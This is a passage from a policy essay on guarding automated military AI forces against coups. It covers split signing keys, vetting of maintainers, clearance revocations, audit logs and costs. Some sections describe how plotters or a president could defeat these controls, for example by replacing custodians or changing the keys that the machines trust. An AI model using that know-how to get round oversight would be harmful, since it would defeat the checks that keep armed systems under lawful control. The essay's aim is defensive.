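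The figures also cover only one moment. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that insider threats are improbable on any given day but very likely over time (Stanford News, *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, 2017). If the force replaces four of its 20 signers every year, 60 people will have held the job after ten years. The chance that at least one of them was disloyal when hired is about 26%.

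### What the independence assumption hides

Engineers on the same team share managers, news and friends, and a political crisis reaches all of them at once. Suppose all 20 signers are loyal in 99 years out of 100, but in the hundredth a crisis divides the country and each has a 50% chance of siding with the plotters. The average share who are disloyal is still 0.5%. The chance that at least one is disloyal in a given year falls from 9.5% to about 1%, but the chance that at least three are disloyal is also about 1%, some 75 times the figure in the table.

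A rule that three people must sign is thus much weaker in a crisis than it appears in the table, and a crisis is when plotters are most likely to act. Choosing signers from different organisations, regions and professional backgrounds would help, though no selection can guarantee that they will disagree. Plotters will also look for a signer with a grievance, or two signers who are old friends.

Adding signers can also make each of them less careful. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra guards might make a nuclear site less secure, partly because each guard may leave the work to the others. In one of his examples, a guard working alone is 75% effective, and every additional guard lowers each guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, combined effectiveness peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to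 zero with six.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If each additional guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the best team has about five members and is 92% effective. Bunn also pointed out that a larger group is more likely to include a traitor but has enough people to ensure that nobody does a critical job alone. A force that cut its signers to three or four might have to give up that protection whenever someone fell ill.

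Neither Sagan nor Bunn had the data to settle the question for guards, and Bunn proposed collecting it from mock attacks. A force could collect similar data on signers by sending flawed releases to teams of two, three and five and comparing how many flaws each size of team catches.

### Iran's air force technicians

Iran had one of the best-equipped air forces in the world before its revolution, and technicians called homafars kept its American jets flying. They had expensive training and earned more than ordinary soldiers. But they served under long contracts and could not normally become officers, which many resented.

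The Shah left the country on 16 January 1979, and Khomeini returned from exile on 1 February. A week later, air force personnel publicly saluted Khomeini. *The Air Force Salutes Their Leader* places the salute three days before the revolution's final victory. NIAC's *Homafaran 2.0* (2010) reports that a "fairly large number" of homafars defected.

On the night of 9 February, homafars at an air base in Tehran fought soldiers of the Imperial Guard. Civilians joined in, weapons from the base reached the crowds, and the fighting spread across the city. On 11 February the armed forces' commanders declared themselves neutral, and the Shah's last government fell.

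The head of an official Iranian archive said the air force's obedience to Khomeini had surprised the Shah's regime, according to IBNA's *Air Force's Role in Islamic Revolution* (2012). He was speaking at the launch of a book on the air force's part in the revolution, so he had reason to dramatize the story. But the regime had spent so much on these technicians that it may well have counted on their loyalty.

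The case of the homafars suggests that good pay and training may not be enough to keep technicians loyal, especially if they have no route to promotion. It is weaker evidence that technical access gives people political power, because the homafars fought with rifles alongside a crowd, and their control over the jets mattered much less. They were also far from alone in turning against the government, since an estimated 60% of military personnel deserted during the uprising.

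The episode was a revolution and not a coup, but it fits Singh's theory fairly well. When men in uniform saluted Khomeini in public, every other unit could see that the armed forces were splitting.

### Technicians in other coups

Technicians have also stayed loyal to elected governments, but their loyalty has not always prevented a coup. In Chile in 1973, enlisted sailors tried to warn left-wing politicians that naval officers were planning a coup. The navy arrested dozens of them in August, and the coup went ahead in September. The sailors ran the ships' equipment, but their officers could arrest and replace them.

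In Turkey in 2016, soldiers landed at the headquarters of the satellite company Türksat to take television channels off the air. They killed two employees who, according to Turkish accounts, had refused to help. The soldiers controlled the building but failed to stop the broadcasts, evidently because they lacked the skills or the help they needed.

Coup plotters in Kenya had a similar problem in August 1982. Junior airmen seized air bases and the national radio station and announced that they had overthrown the government. They could not fly the jets themselves, so they forced pilots to take off and ordered them to bomb targets in Nairobi, but the pilots dropped the bombs in a forest. The army stayed loyal and defeated the airmen within about a day.

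These few well-known cases are not a representative sample, because historians are more likely to mention technicians who did something remarkable than those who stayed at home. But in both Turkey and Kenya, plotters needed skilled people and could not make them cooperate. Automation could remove that obstacle if an AI agent can do the skilled work for anyone with the right password.

### Fewer coups in mechanised armies

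Tanks offer a rough precedent for what happens when machines replace some of an army's soldiers. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) counts the armoured vehicles per 100 ground troops in armies around the world from 1979 to 2019. Its data cover 6,153 country-years (one country in one year), of which 155, or 2.5%, had at least one coup attempt.

Armies that were more mechanised attempted fewer coups. The estimated risk of an attempt in a given year was 3.5% for an army with no armoured vehicles and 1.8% for one with about three per 100 soldiers. The pattern held after controlling for military spending, wealth, population, type of government and recent conflict. Mechanisation made no difference to whether an attempt succeeded.

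One possible explanation is that new equipment keeps officers happy. The political scientist Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to give their armies "toys". Choulis and colleagues think this is incomplete, partly because the pattern remains when spending is held constant. They prefer an explanation based on Singh's theory, in which officers are less willing to attempt a coup with tanks because they know how it could go wrong. If plotters misjudge their support, tanks on both sides may fight in the middle of the capital, with terrible losses. Tank columns are also easy to notice and hard to move through a city, and their bases are usually outside it. In 2016 Turkish civilians blocked the gates of some bases so that the tanks could not leave.

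The evidence for the pattern is fairly good, but the explanation is less well supported because nobody can observe the plots that officers decided against. Mechanisation also changes slowly, so the study relies largely on comparing different countries, which may differ in unmeasured ways. Including an army's level of mechanisation improved coup forecasts only slightly. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the average score rose from 0.817 to 0.822, and in three of ten trials the forecasts were better without it.

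The comparison with an automated force is weaker still. Mechanised armies still have thousands of soldiers, any of whom can refuse to drive or fire. A crowd can hear a tank column coming and try to block it, but can do neither with a software update. Plotters who ground the loyal units' drones may not have to fight anyone. If Choulis and colleagues are right that the fear of a bloody failure deters coups, automation could make coups more likely by reducing that fear.

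A failed update could still be very bloody if it left two groups of armed machines fighting in a city. Engineers may understand that risk better than most people, just as Quinlivan thought technical training made officers more aware of what could go wrong in a coup. A force can strengthen this deterrent by having separate teams maintain different units' software and hold different keys, so anyone who captured one part of the force would still have to face the rest.

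## When the government that runs the vetting is the threat

Separate keys and teams make it harder for plotters inside a force to capture all of it. They help much less when the plotter is the president or the company head who appoints the teams. Coup-proofing protects whoever holds power, whether or not they rule lawfully, and vetting can do the same. A leader planning a self-coup could use vetting to remove engineers who would refuse an unlawful order and promote those who would obey.

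Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state, military officials and AI company leaders the people most likely to plot a coup. They want AI companies to make their security "robust against senior executives", and governments to ensure that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But one person cannot easily remove limits built into the technology, and a leader who never sees a clear opportunity for a coup may never attempt one.

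Banerjee and Aarne consider a different list of attackers: foreign states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorists. They want US intelligence agencies to test AI companies' defences. That makes sense against Chinese spies, but it would also give a president planning a self-coup a detailed account of the companies' weak points.

### Loyalty to a constitution, an office or a person

American military officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, and their oath does not mention the president. Enlisted personnel swear to defend the Constitution and also to obey the president's orders, within military law. Chinese soldiers swear to obey the leadership of the Communist Party. From 1934 German soldiers swore unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name, and some officers later gave that oath as their reason for not joining the plot against him.

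A contractor's engineer usually swears no oath. The engineer signs a promise to keep secrets and passes an investigation that looks for "loyalty to the United States", in the words of a 1995 executive order. In normal times nobody needs to decide whether that means loyalty to the Constitution, the presidency or the president, because obeying one rarely means defying another. In a self-coup, obeying the president means defying the Constitution, and the officials who interpret the phrase would work for the president.

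### What courts can review

The president controls clearances through the director of national intelligence, who sets the rules, and the agency heads who apply them. The president can dismiss any of them. In July 2026 the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a 30% cut in his office's staff, according to *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Courts have mostly declined to review security clearance decisions since the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base who lost his job when the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record. The justices ruled 5–3 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for that refusal. They reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about how someone will behave, and that outsiders lack the expertise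 to second-guess it.

The justices also wrote that the president's power over secrets comes from the Constitution. Fisher (2009) points out in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* that officials have since cited the case for broad and even unchecked presidential powers, although it began as a dispute about what Congress meant in a statute. The opinion did leave Congress room to legislate otherwise.

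Lower courts now distinguish the merits of a clearance decision from how the agency reached it. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that judges could not hear even a constitutional challenge to the merits of an individual decision. But its earlier rulings let judges examine the process, for example whether investigators asked unconstitutional questions.

Most people who lose a clearance want to challenge the merits of the decision, and they usually fail. In April 2026, an appeals court ruled against a former Homeland Security employee who said officials had stalled his clearance in retaliation for discrimination complaints, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

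Appeals stay inside the executive branch. An agency head can withhold any step of the appeal by certifying that it would damage national security, and that certification is final. Whistleblowers can ask a panel of inspectors general to look for retaliation, but the panel can only recommend a remedy.

### The revocations of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the security clearances of a list of opponents, saying their access was "no longer in the national interest" (Michigan Public, 2025). The list included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and New York's attorney general, Letitia James (ACLU of D.C., *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, 2026).

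The order also revoked the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents government whistleblowers. An engineer who reports an unlawful change to a classified system may need a lawyer who is cleared to read the evidence, so losing such lawyers weakens protections for reporting. Zaid sued, and in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the only reason for the revocation was Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government, and that no agency had assessed whether he was a security risk. Ali blocked the revocation while the case continued.

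Trump also ordered agencies to suspend clearances at several law firms. Four trial judges struck down such orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). One of them, Judge Beryl Howell, wrote in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that no president had issued orders like these before.

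The government appealed, arguing that only the executive may decide who sees secrets. At the hearing in May 2026, its lawyer said that courts could not review a clearance revocation even if the president had acted because of someone's race or because they refused to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. Under that rule, no judge could stop a president from removing every custodian of a signing key who refused an unlawful update.

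Even Ali's ruling gives engineers only modest protection. Zaid won because the government skipped its usual process. If officials had opened a file, interviewed him and written an individual assessment, the 2024 appeals ruling would probably have prevented the court from reviewing their decision. A leader who wants to remove an inconvenient engineer could therefore follow those steps and probably avoid review.

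In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that 37 current and former officials had lost their clearances. At least three were serving senior officials, who also lost their jobs, according to Barnes and Haberman of the New York Times. One of them was Vinh Nguyen, the NSA data scientist who later called for Congress to write AI safeguards into law. The NSA's acting director had asked Gabbard to spare him, but she refused, according to WMAL's *NSA boss tried to save scientist from clearance purge* (2025). A political appointee could thus remove a leading AI specialist against the wishes of the agency that employed him.

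Gabbard called a clearance "a privilege, not a right" and accused the 37 people who lost theirs of politicising and leaking intelligence. Some of them may have done so, but one, Harry Hannah, writes in *Purged by Tweet* (2026) that after 41 years in intelligence work he received no warning, interview or specific allegation.

The government gave a more specific reason in August 2026, when the Pentagon revoked former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall's eligibility for a security clearance. CBS News' *Pentagon revokes security clearance of former Air Force chief* (2026) reports that officials accused him of telling the media about Air Force One's classified capabilities. A real leak would justify losing access. *Former Air Force Secretary To Sue Over Clearance Revocation* (Albert L, 2026) reports that Kendall said he was mystified, had learned of the decision from a tweet and would sue.

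### Polygraphs to find leaks and critics

In April 2025 the FBI confirmed that it was using polygraphs to find people who had leaked to the media. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the FBI's spokesperson cited the seriousness of the leaks, while current and former officials described a climate of fear. By July, examiners had also asked agents whether they had ever disparaged the FBI's director, Kash Patel, according to Axios' *Trump's paranoid security state* (2025).

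Vetters can reasonably ask whether someone gave away secrets, but asking whether they insulted the director tests loyalty to a person. Polygraphs are too inaccurate to settle either question, yet they can still frighten engineers out of speaking up, which a force needs them to do.

Defense One's *FBI Director Kash Patel waived polygraph tests for deputy, senior staff* (2025) reports that the same director excused three of his own appointees, his deputy Dan Bongino and two other senior staff, from the polygraph normally required for access to the most sensitive information.

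In May 2026 reporters learned of polygraphs for more than two dozen members of FBI Director Kash Patel's security detail and other staff. International Business Times UK's *Kash Patel Orders Lie Detector Tests For Dozens Of Personnel* reports that the group included several IT specialists. Patel told the Senate that he does not order polygraphs, but people familiar with the tests told the New York Times that he had ordered them, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FBI Director Kash Patel targets press* (2026).

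In 2025, the Pentagon drafted a plan to randomly polygraph about 5,000 people in the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff, including contractors, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025). During the war with Iran, investigators polygraphed officers and civilians to find out who had told reporters about munitions shortages (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon issues polygraph tests in hunt for leakers of munition shortages*). That information could have helped Iran, so the Pentagon had a stronger case than the FBI did.

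### Truman's loyalty program

In March 1947 President Truman ordered a loyalty check on every civilian federal employee and applicant. Soviet spying was a real problem, and Republicans were accusing the administration of ignoring it. The FBI checked names against its files and investigated suspicious cases, which loyalty boards then decided. Accused employees often could not learn who had informed on them.

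By 1953 the program had checked about 4.7 million people. The boards dismissed or rejected about 560, and roughly 6,800 resigned or withdrew their applications, some for unrelated reasons. At those rates, a force of 2,000 maintainers would probably dismiss nobody and lose about three people through resignation or withdrawal.

Seth Richardson, who chaired the program's review board, told senators in 1950 that the program had not uncovered a single case of espionage. Yet there were spies in the government. In 1949 the FBI arrested Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst who was passing information to the Soviet Union, but it had identified her from decoded Soviet messages, not through the program. The same year, Richardson's board cleared William Remington, an economist whom a former Soviet courier had accused of passing secrets. A jury later convicted him of lying about it under oath.

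The program may have deterred spies from applying, though nobody can measure that effect. The United States also lost a leading rocket engineer because of the suspicions of the period. In 1950 the military revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born scientist in California, over alleged communist ties. The government kept him in the country for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led missile development.

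### First Departments and Chinese political review

Soviet institutes and factories that did secret work had a First Department, a security office that reported to both the director and the KGB, the state security agency. It controlled clearances, secret documents and copying machines, and it had a say over foreign travel and publications. Relatives abroad or a Jewish background could block an engineer's career. People who had done secret work might wait years for permission to emigrate.

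The First Departments did not stop Adolf Tolkachev, a radar engineer in Moscow, from giving the CIA thousands of pages about Soviet aircraft and missiles between 1979 and 1985. He could borrow secret documents through his institute's First Department, and nobody adequately checked whether he needed them for his work. The KGB caught him after a former CIA employee betrayed him. Tolkachev hated the Soviet system partly because the state had executed his wife's mother and imprisoned her father, so political persecution had helped create the kind of insider the First Departments were meant to stop.

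The KGB is also the clearest example of a vetting agency turning against the state. Its chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, helped lead the failed coup of August 1991. Even the KGB's own special forces were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament for him, despite years of political screening by the agency.

In China, political review is part of hiring for military and secret work. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, requires people in secret posts to have good "political quality" as well as the necessary skills. Employers check them before appointment and again later. People in these posts need permission to travel abroad, and they remain under restrictions for a time after leaving the job. For military posts, reviewers may also examine close relatives.

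There is little reliable evidence on how the Chinese Communist Party's political review affects engineers. Since 2023 the party has removed two former defence ministers, commanders of its missile force and executives of state weapons companies, mostly over alleged corruption. All of them had presumably passed political review many times. The review may still keep out open critics, but these cases suggest it is poor at finding people who profess loyalty while serving themselves.

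### Remedies and how a leader could defeat them

Suppose a president needs signatures from three of five custodians for an unlawful update, and nine people in ten would refuse. If the president could replace each refuser immediately, finding three who would sign would take about 30 people on average (3 ÷ 0.1) and might take a day. If new signers had to wait three days before they could act, the search would take about three weeks. But a president who already knew three willing people could appoint them and wait only three days, so someone other than the president has to choose the replacements.

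Congress could move vetting decisions about the most powerful maintainers to a board outside the agencies that employ them. An agency could immediately suspend an engineer it considers dangerous, but the board would have to confirm the suspension within days and give reasons. Barnes and Haberman report that Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill to set standards for clearances and prevent political abuse.

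Such a board might have slowed the August 2025 revocations by requiring a reason for each one. It would be weaker against a president who claimed constitutional power to overrule it, particularly as the Supreme Court has grown less willing to let Congress protect executive officials from dismissal. Canada lets an independent agency investigate complaints about lost clearances, but the agency can only make recommendations.

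If the executive held two of five signing keys, and the legislature and courts chose the other custodians, no president could release an update alone. In the United States, this arrangement would probably be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 and 1986 that Congress cannot veto executive actions by itself or give executive work to an official it can remove.

A weaker version might survive, in which machines reject any update that has not first appeared in a log held by Congress. Congress could see each release but not block it. Either version fails if the president can order technicians to change which keys the machines trust, so changing those keys needs at least as much protection as releasing software.

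Auditors who answer to the legislature could employ engineers to compare running software with approved versions and look for missing logs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the obvious candidate because its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove them. Audits take months and would not stop a coup already under way, but they might reveal the preparations. The auditors would need access that a president could refuse, and Trump's November order on contractors' dealings with Congress could make vendors less forthcoming.

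**Inspectors general should be hard to dismiss.** US law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's, without doing so. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, since Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again. A better rule would keep inspectors in office until the notice period ended, with access to the logs and the right to report directly to Congress, because even 30 days could be long enough to expose a plot.

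### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An AI company could give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, much as US regulators station examiners inside large banks. Those evaluators might notice a chief executive bypassing the rules on model weights, something the company's own staff may be afraid to report.

A company that invites evaluators in can also send them away unless a law or contract prevents it, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal power over the bank. The company may reasonably want to remove trade secrets from the evaluators' reports, but a broad right to redact or delay those reports could hide the misconduct the evaluators were there to find. Evaluators should be able to report urgent concerns to a legislative committee immediately, even if the public version has to wait, because a warning that arrives after a coup is too late to help prevent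 it.

Even with good terms, a small team could not watch everyone who can change a model, and it might miss a secret loyalty.

The arrangement would be harder to use on military networks because evaluators there would need clearances, and a president who wanted them out could revoke their clearances.

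## What the controls cost

Vetting costs a government money even if the government never abuses it. The fees are small compared with the salaries of engineers waiting for a decision. Vetting also drives away some recruits and creates files worth stealing.

### Fees and the NBIS computer system

The Pentagon pays $6,240 for each top-secret investigation and the decision that follows it, and $735 for the secret-clearance equivalent, according to DCSA (2025). DCSA can add $990 if the investigation has to cover time abroad. DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* shows that the price of the top-secret investigation alone fell from $5,596 in fiscal 2018 to $4,435 in 2024, then rose by a third to $5,890 in 2026, so most of that rise reversed the earlier cut.

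Continuous vetting, the newer system, costs the Pentagon $94.80 per person a year, including follow-up of alerts. A top-secret reinvestigation costs $3,580, or $716 a year if it happens every five years, but it includes interviews that continuous vetting mostly omits.

The cost of the computer system used for vetting has been harder to control. The Pentagon began developing the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. By the end of fiscal 2024, it had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and on keeping the old systems running. It paused the project that year and now plans to modernise the old systems instead of building an entirely new one. Czyz told Congress in February 2026 that the Pentagon expected to spend another $2.2 billion through fiscal 2031.

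GAO considers that cost estimate reliable, but not the schedule, under which development ends in fiscal 2027. The program's managers have not identified which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late, and replied that doing so would misrepresent their flexible way of working. GAO's argument is stronger, because officials had postponed at least 46% of the NBIS milestones in the wider reform plan within a year.

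Spread over 15 years, the $4.6 billion comes to about $150 for each of the roughly 2 million investigations DCSA conducts annually. The fees may already include some of that cost. The delays probably do more harm than the cost, because a third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting.

### How long a clearance takes

The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA's investigations for high-risk jobs, including those that need a top-secret clearance, took an average of 82 days between April and June 2026. Earlier reports averaged only the fastest 90% of cases, a method Congress established in 2004, which would have given 67 days. The two figures imply that the slowest tenth took an average of about 217 days ((82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1). Engineers with relatives in several countries are more likely to be in that tenth than those who have never lived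 abroad, so the old method probably left out some of the longest delays for AI specialists.

The investigation is only one stage of a process that, for high-risk jobs in early 2026, took 148 days from application to decision. The council projected 146 days for the following quarter, against a target of 75. The 148-day and 146-day figures apparently still leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

The average time for a top-secret clearance has recently fallen. It grew between fiscal 2022 and 2025, reaching 206 days in early 2025 against a goal of 114, and peaked at 220 days that summer. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also reduced its pending cases from 259,000 in mid-2024 to 101,000 in early 2026.

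By June 2026 the backlog was growing again. The council gives it as 121,000 cases in its main report and more than 152,000 in its supplementary figures. It does not explain the difference, but the 27,000 alerts awaiting investigation could account for most of it. Both figures are far below the 725,000 cases of April 2018, though waits may lengthen if the backlog keeps growing.

Older waiting times are hard to compare with these. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that from 2020 to 2024 DCSA had excluded the slowest cases separately from its calculations for each stage of the process, which made every stage look faster than it was. At one agency, the average time to start a case appeared to be 28 days instead of 36. Official figures also left out the time applicants spent filling in and correcting the questionnaire, which could add 15 days.

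AI may shorten the wait. A DCSA official described using it to make many small decisions and pass the results to a person (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Even moderate-risk investigations took an average of 57 days between April and June, so "months to hours" presumably describes certain steps or simple cases.

### Effects on recruitment

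Only US citizens can normally hold a US security clearance, and a large share of AI researchers grew up elsewhere. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that of the top AI researchers working in the United States in 2022, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those with foreign degrees have become citizens, so these figures do not show how many could get a clearance. But citizens with close family in China may also face a long investigation. The clearance rules therefore keep some of the country's best engineers off this work, while protecting mainly against foreign spies.

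There is less evidence about people who could get a clearance but won't wait for one. The Performance Accountability Council says that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of vetting, but gives no number. In September 2026 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance while it tried to rebuild its workforce, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Some of them will presumably take other jobs.

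Job boards report that staff with security clearances earn more, but their surveys compare people in different jobs and cities. Nobody seems to have measured how much extra pay an AI engineer would want for accepting vetting.

Monitoring has been studied more. In 2022 the psychologists Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar combined dozens of studies of electronic monitoring at work. Monitored employees were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed, and they performed no better. They also reported slightly more misconduct, though that may be because employers monitor where they already expect trouble. These effects are too small to justify abandoning monitoring. But the studies covered people who had stayed in monitored jobs, so they would not include an engineer who refuses to work under monitoring.

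### The 2015 theft of vetting records

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then held most of the government's background investigations, disclosed that hackers had stolen federal employees' personnel files and, in a separate theft, information on people who had applied for clearances and on their families. Together the thefts affected about 22.1 million people, and US officials privately blamed China.

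Hackers stole background investigation records on 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM). OPM first estimated that they had taken the fingerprints of about 1.1 million people, then raised the figure to 5.6 million (OPM, 2015). The hackers had used a contractor's login, and a House committee later concluded that a second login step could have kept them out.

Clearance questionnaires collect information about debts, drug use and foreign relatives, which a spy agency also wants about anyone it hopes to recruit or blackmail. The breach of federal personnel records also endangered people whose files were not stolen. The stolen data included records on State Department employees, so the hackers could guess that embassy staff missing from those records worked in intelligence (CNN, 2015). The CIA withdrew a number of officers from Beijing as a precaution, according to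 HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*.

OPM signed two contracts for identity protection, one worth $340 million and the other up to $416 million, which together come to at most about $34 per person affected. Government Executive's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026) reports that OPM decided not to extend the service because it was expensive and few people had made claims. Victims also won a settlement of up to $63 million, but only about 5,000 people received money, $4.8 million in all. In August 2026, with coverage due to end on 30 September, lawmakers proposed protection for life (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OPM breach victims could get identity protection for life*). Identity protection helps against fraud but can't undo the exposure of other stolen information, such as a list of someone's foreign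 relatives.

The government is now moving vetting records into a single repository. This should help people change jobs without repeating checks, but it also lets a thief take more at once. A breach of military personnel data, disclosed in September 2026, exposed Social Security numbers, job specialties and other details of nearly 2.8 million living people, according to Federal News Network's *More than 3 million people affected by military data breach* (2026). Job specialties alone could help a foreign agency or a coup plotter pick out software staff.

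The hypothetical force's most dangerous file would list the 20 people with signing or release rights, along with their debts and grievances. The force should keep this file apart from the main database, record everyone who opens it, and delete details that investigators no longer need.

### A yearly budget for 2,000 maintainers

If a tenth of the 2,000 maintainers leave each year, the force must hire 200 people. A simple estimate puts the cost of waiting for vetting at $18 million a year, assuming each hire waits 150 days at $600 a day and does nothing useful in the meantime.

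Current figures lead to a similar result. The 146-day wait is about 104 working days. The best official stand-in for pay is the rate the Department of War bills other federal agencies for Air Force contract staff. Its *Contract Administration Fiscal Year 2026* lists that rate as $116.61 an hour, or about $933 for an eight-hour day. AI engineers may well cost more. The budget below also assumes the 400 hours of code review a week worked out earlier and four analysts to handle monitoring alerts.

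| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for new hires while they wait | 200 people × 104 days × $933 | $19.4 million |
| Code review | 400 hours × 52 weeks × $116.61 | $2.4 million |
| Investigations of new hires | 200 people × $6,240 | $1.2 million |
| Monitoring analysts | 4 people × 2,080 hours × $116.61 | $1.0 million |
| Continuous vetting | 2,000 people × $94.80 | $0.2 million |
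| **Total** | | **$24.2 million** |

Waiting accounts for 80% of the total cost. That total equals about 5% of the maintainers' pay at the same hourly rate, so a rich country could afford it. If AI-written code multiplied the review work by five, review would cost about $12 million, still less than waiting.

Reducing the wait to the council's 75-day target would save more than $9 million a year, over seven times what the force spends on investigations. DCSA sells a priority service for an extra $499 per top-secret case. The service would pay for itself if it saved one working day, but it would give no advantage if every agency bought it.

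The force could avoid most of the waiting cost by not paying recruits until they had a clearance. But then about 80 of its 2,000 posts would be empty at any time (200 × 146 ÷ 365), and more recruits would take jobs elsewhere.

### What interim access saves and risks

About 80% of new government workers start work after a preliminary determination, a decision based on quick checks while the full investigation continues, though only about half of agencies supplied data for that figure. For high-risk jobs, the quick checks take about 24 days, and DCSA does not charge for its automated part. In a GAO survey, an estimated 45% of contractors said these interim decisions had become faster.

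If 160 of the 200 recruits started after 24 days, waiting would cost $6.4 million instead of $19.4 million. But those 160 would each have access for 122 days before a final decision, so about 53 people would be in that position at any time (160 × 122 ÷ 365).

The force would later reject about one of them every three years if its refusal rate matched the Pentagon's 0.2% in fiscal 2021. At the 8.5% the CIA reported for 2015, it would reject about 14 a year, each after roughly four months of access. These figures probably overstate the extra risk of a coup, because even a full investigation seldom exposes supporters of a power grab.

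Interim access is more dangerous when nobody acts on what the later checks find. Auditors found that the Transportation Security Administration had not enforced its own screening rules at about 20 airports, and that some workers had kept active badges for months despite disqualifying notices (Newhouse, 2026, *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*). An inspector general reported that dozens of federal immigration employees had stayed in sensitive jobs despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). The Department of Homeland Security disputes that these employees went years without proper vetting. A force can reduce this danger by making interim access expire automatically unless an official renews it.

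The force can also decide which recruits must wait for a full clearance based on what their jobs will let them do. If the 20 recruits a year who will change code wait, and the other 180 start early after passing the quick checks, waiting costs about $4.8 million. Cloud administrators and people who prepare training data should wait as well, which would raise the cost somewhat. The force can fill signing and release jobs with staff who already have full clearances, so nobody needs interim access for those jobs.

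### Which controls give most for their cost

Many of the cheapest controls limit what one person can do. Choosing code reviewers at random and closing an employee's accounts before a dismissal meeting both cost almost nothing. Having three custodians each spend two hours checking a weekly release before they sign it costs about $36,000 a year in staff time. Limiting release rights to 20 people also lowers the cost of every other check on the people who hold them.

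| Control | For the 20 with signing or release rights | For all 2,000 maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous vetting | $1,900 a year | $190,000 a year |
| A new top-secret investigation every year | $125,000 a year | $12.5 million a year |
| Replacing people removed by a program as strict as the nuclear one | $50,000 to $100,000 a year | $4.9 million to $9.7 million a year |

The last row includes only the pay of replacements waiting for a full clearance, about $97,000 each. It excludes the cost of work that stops when an experienced engineer leaves, which could be far higher on a small team.

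Continuous vetting is cheap enough to cover everyone, even though it mostly finds debts and arrests. Yearly investigations and strict reliability checks make sense for the 20 engineers, but extending them to all 2,000 would cost millions of dollars and remove many who could do little harm alone. A force with a limited budget should pay first for split signing keys, logs that administrators cannot edit, and enough reviewers to read the most dangerous changes properly.
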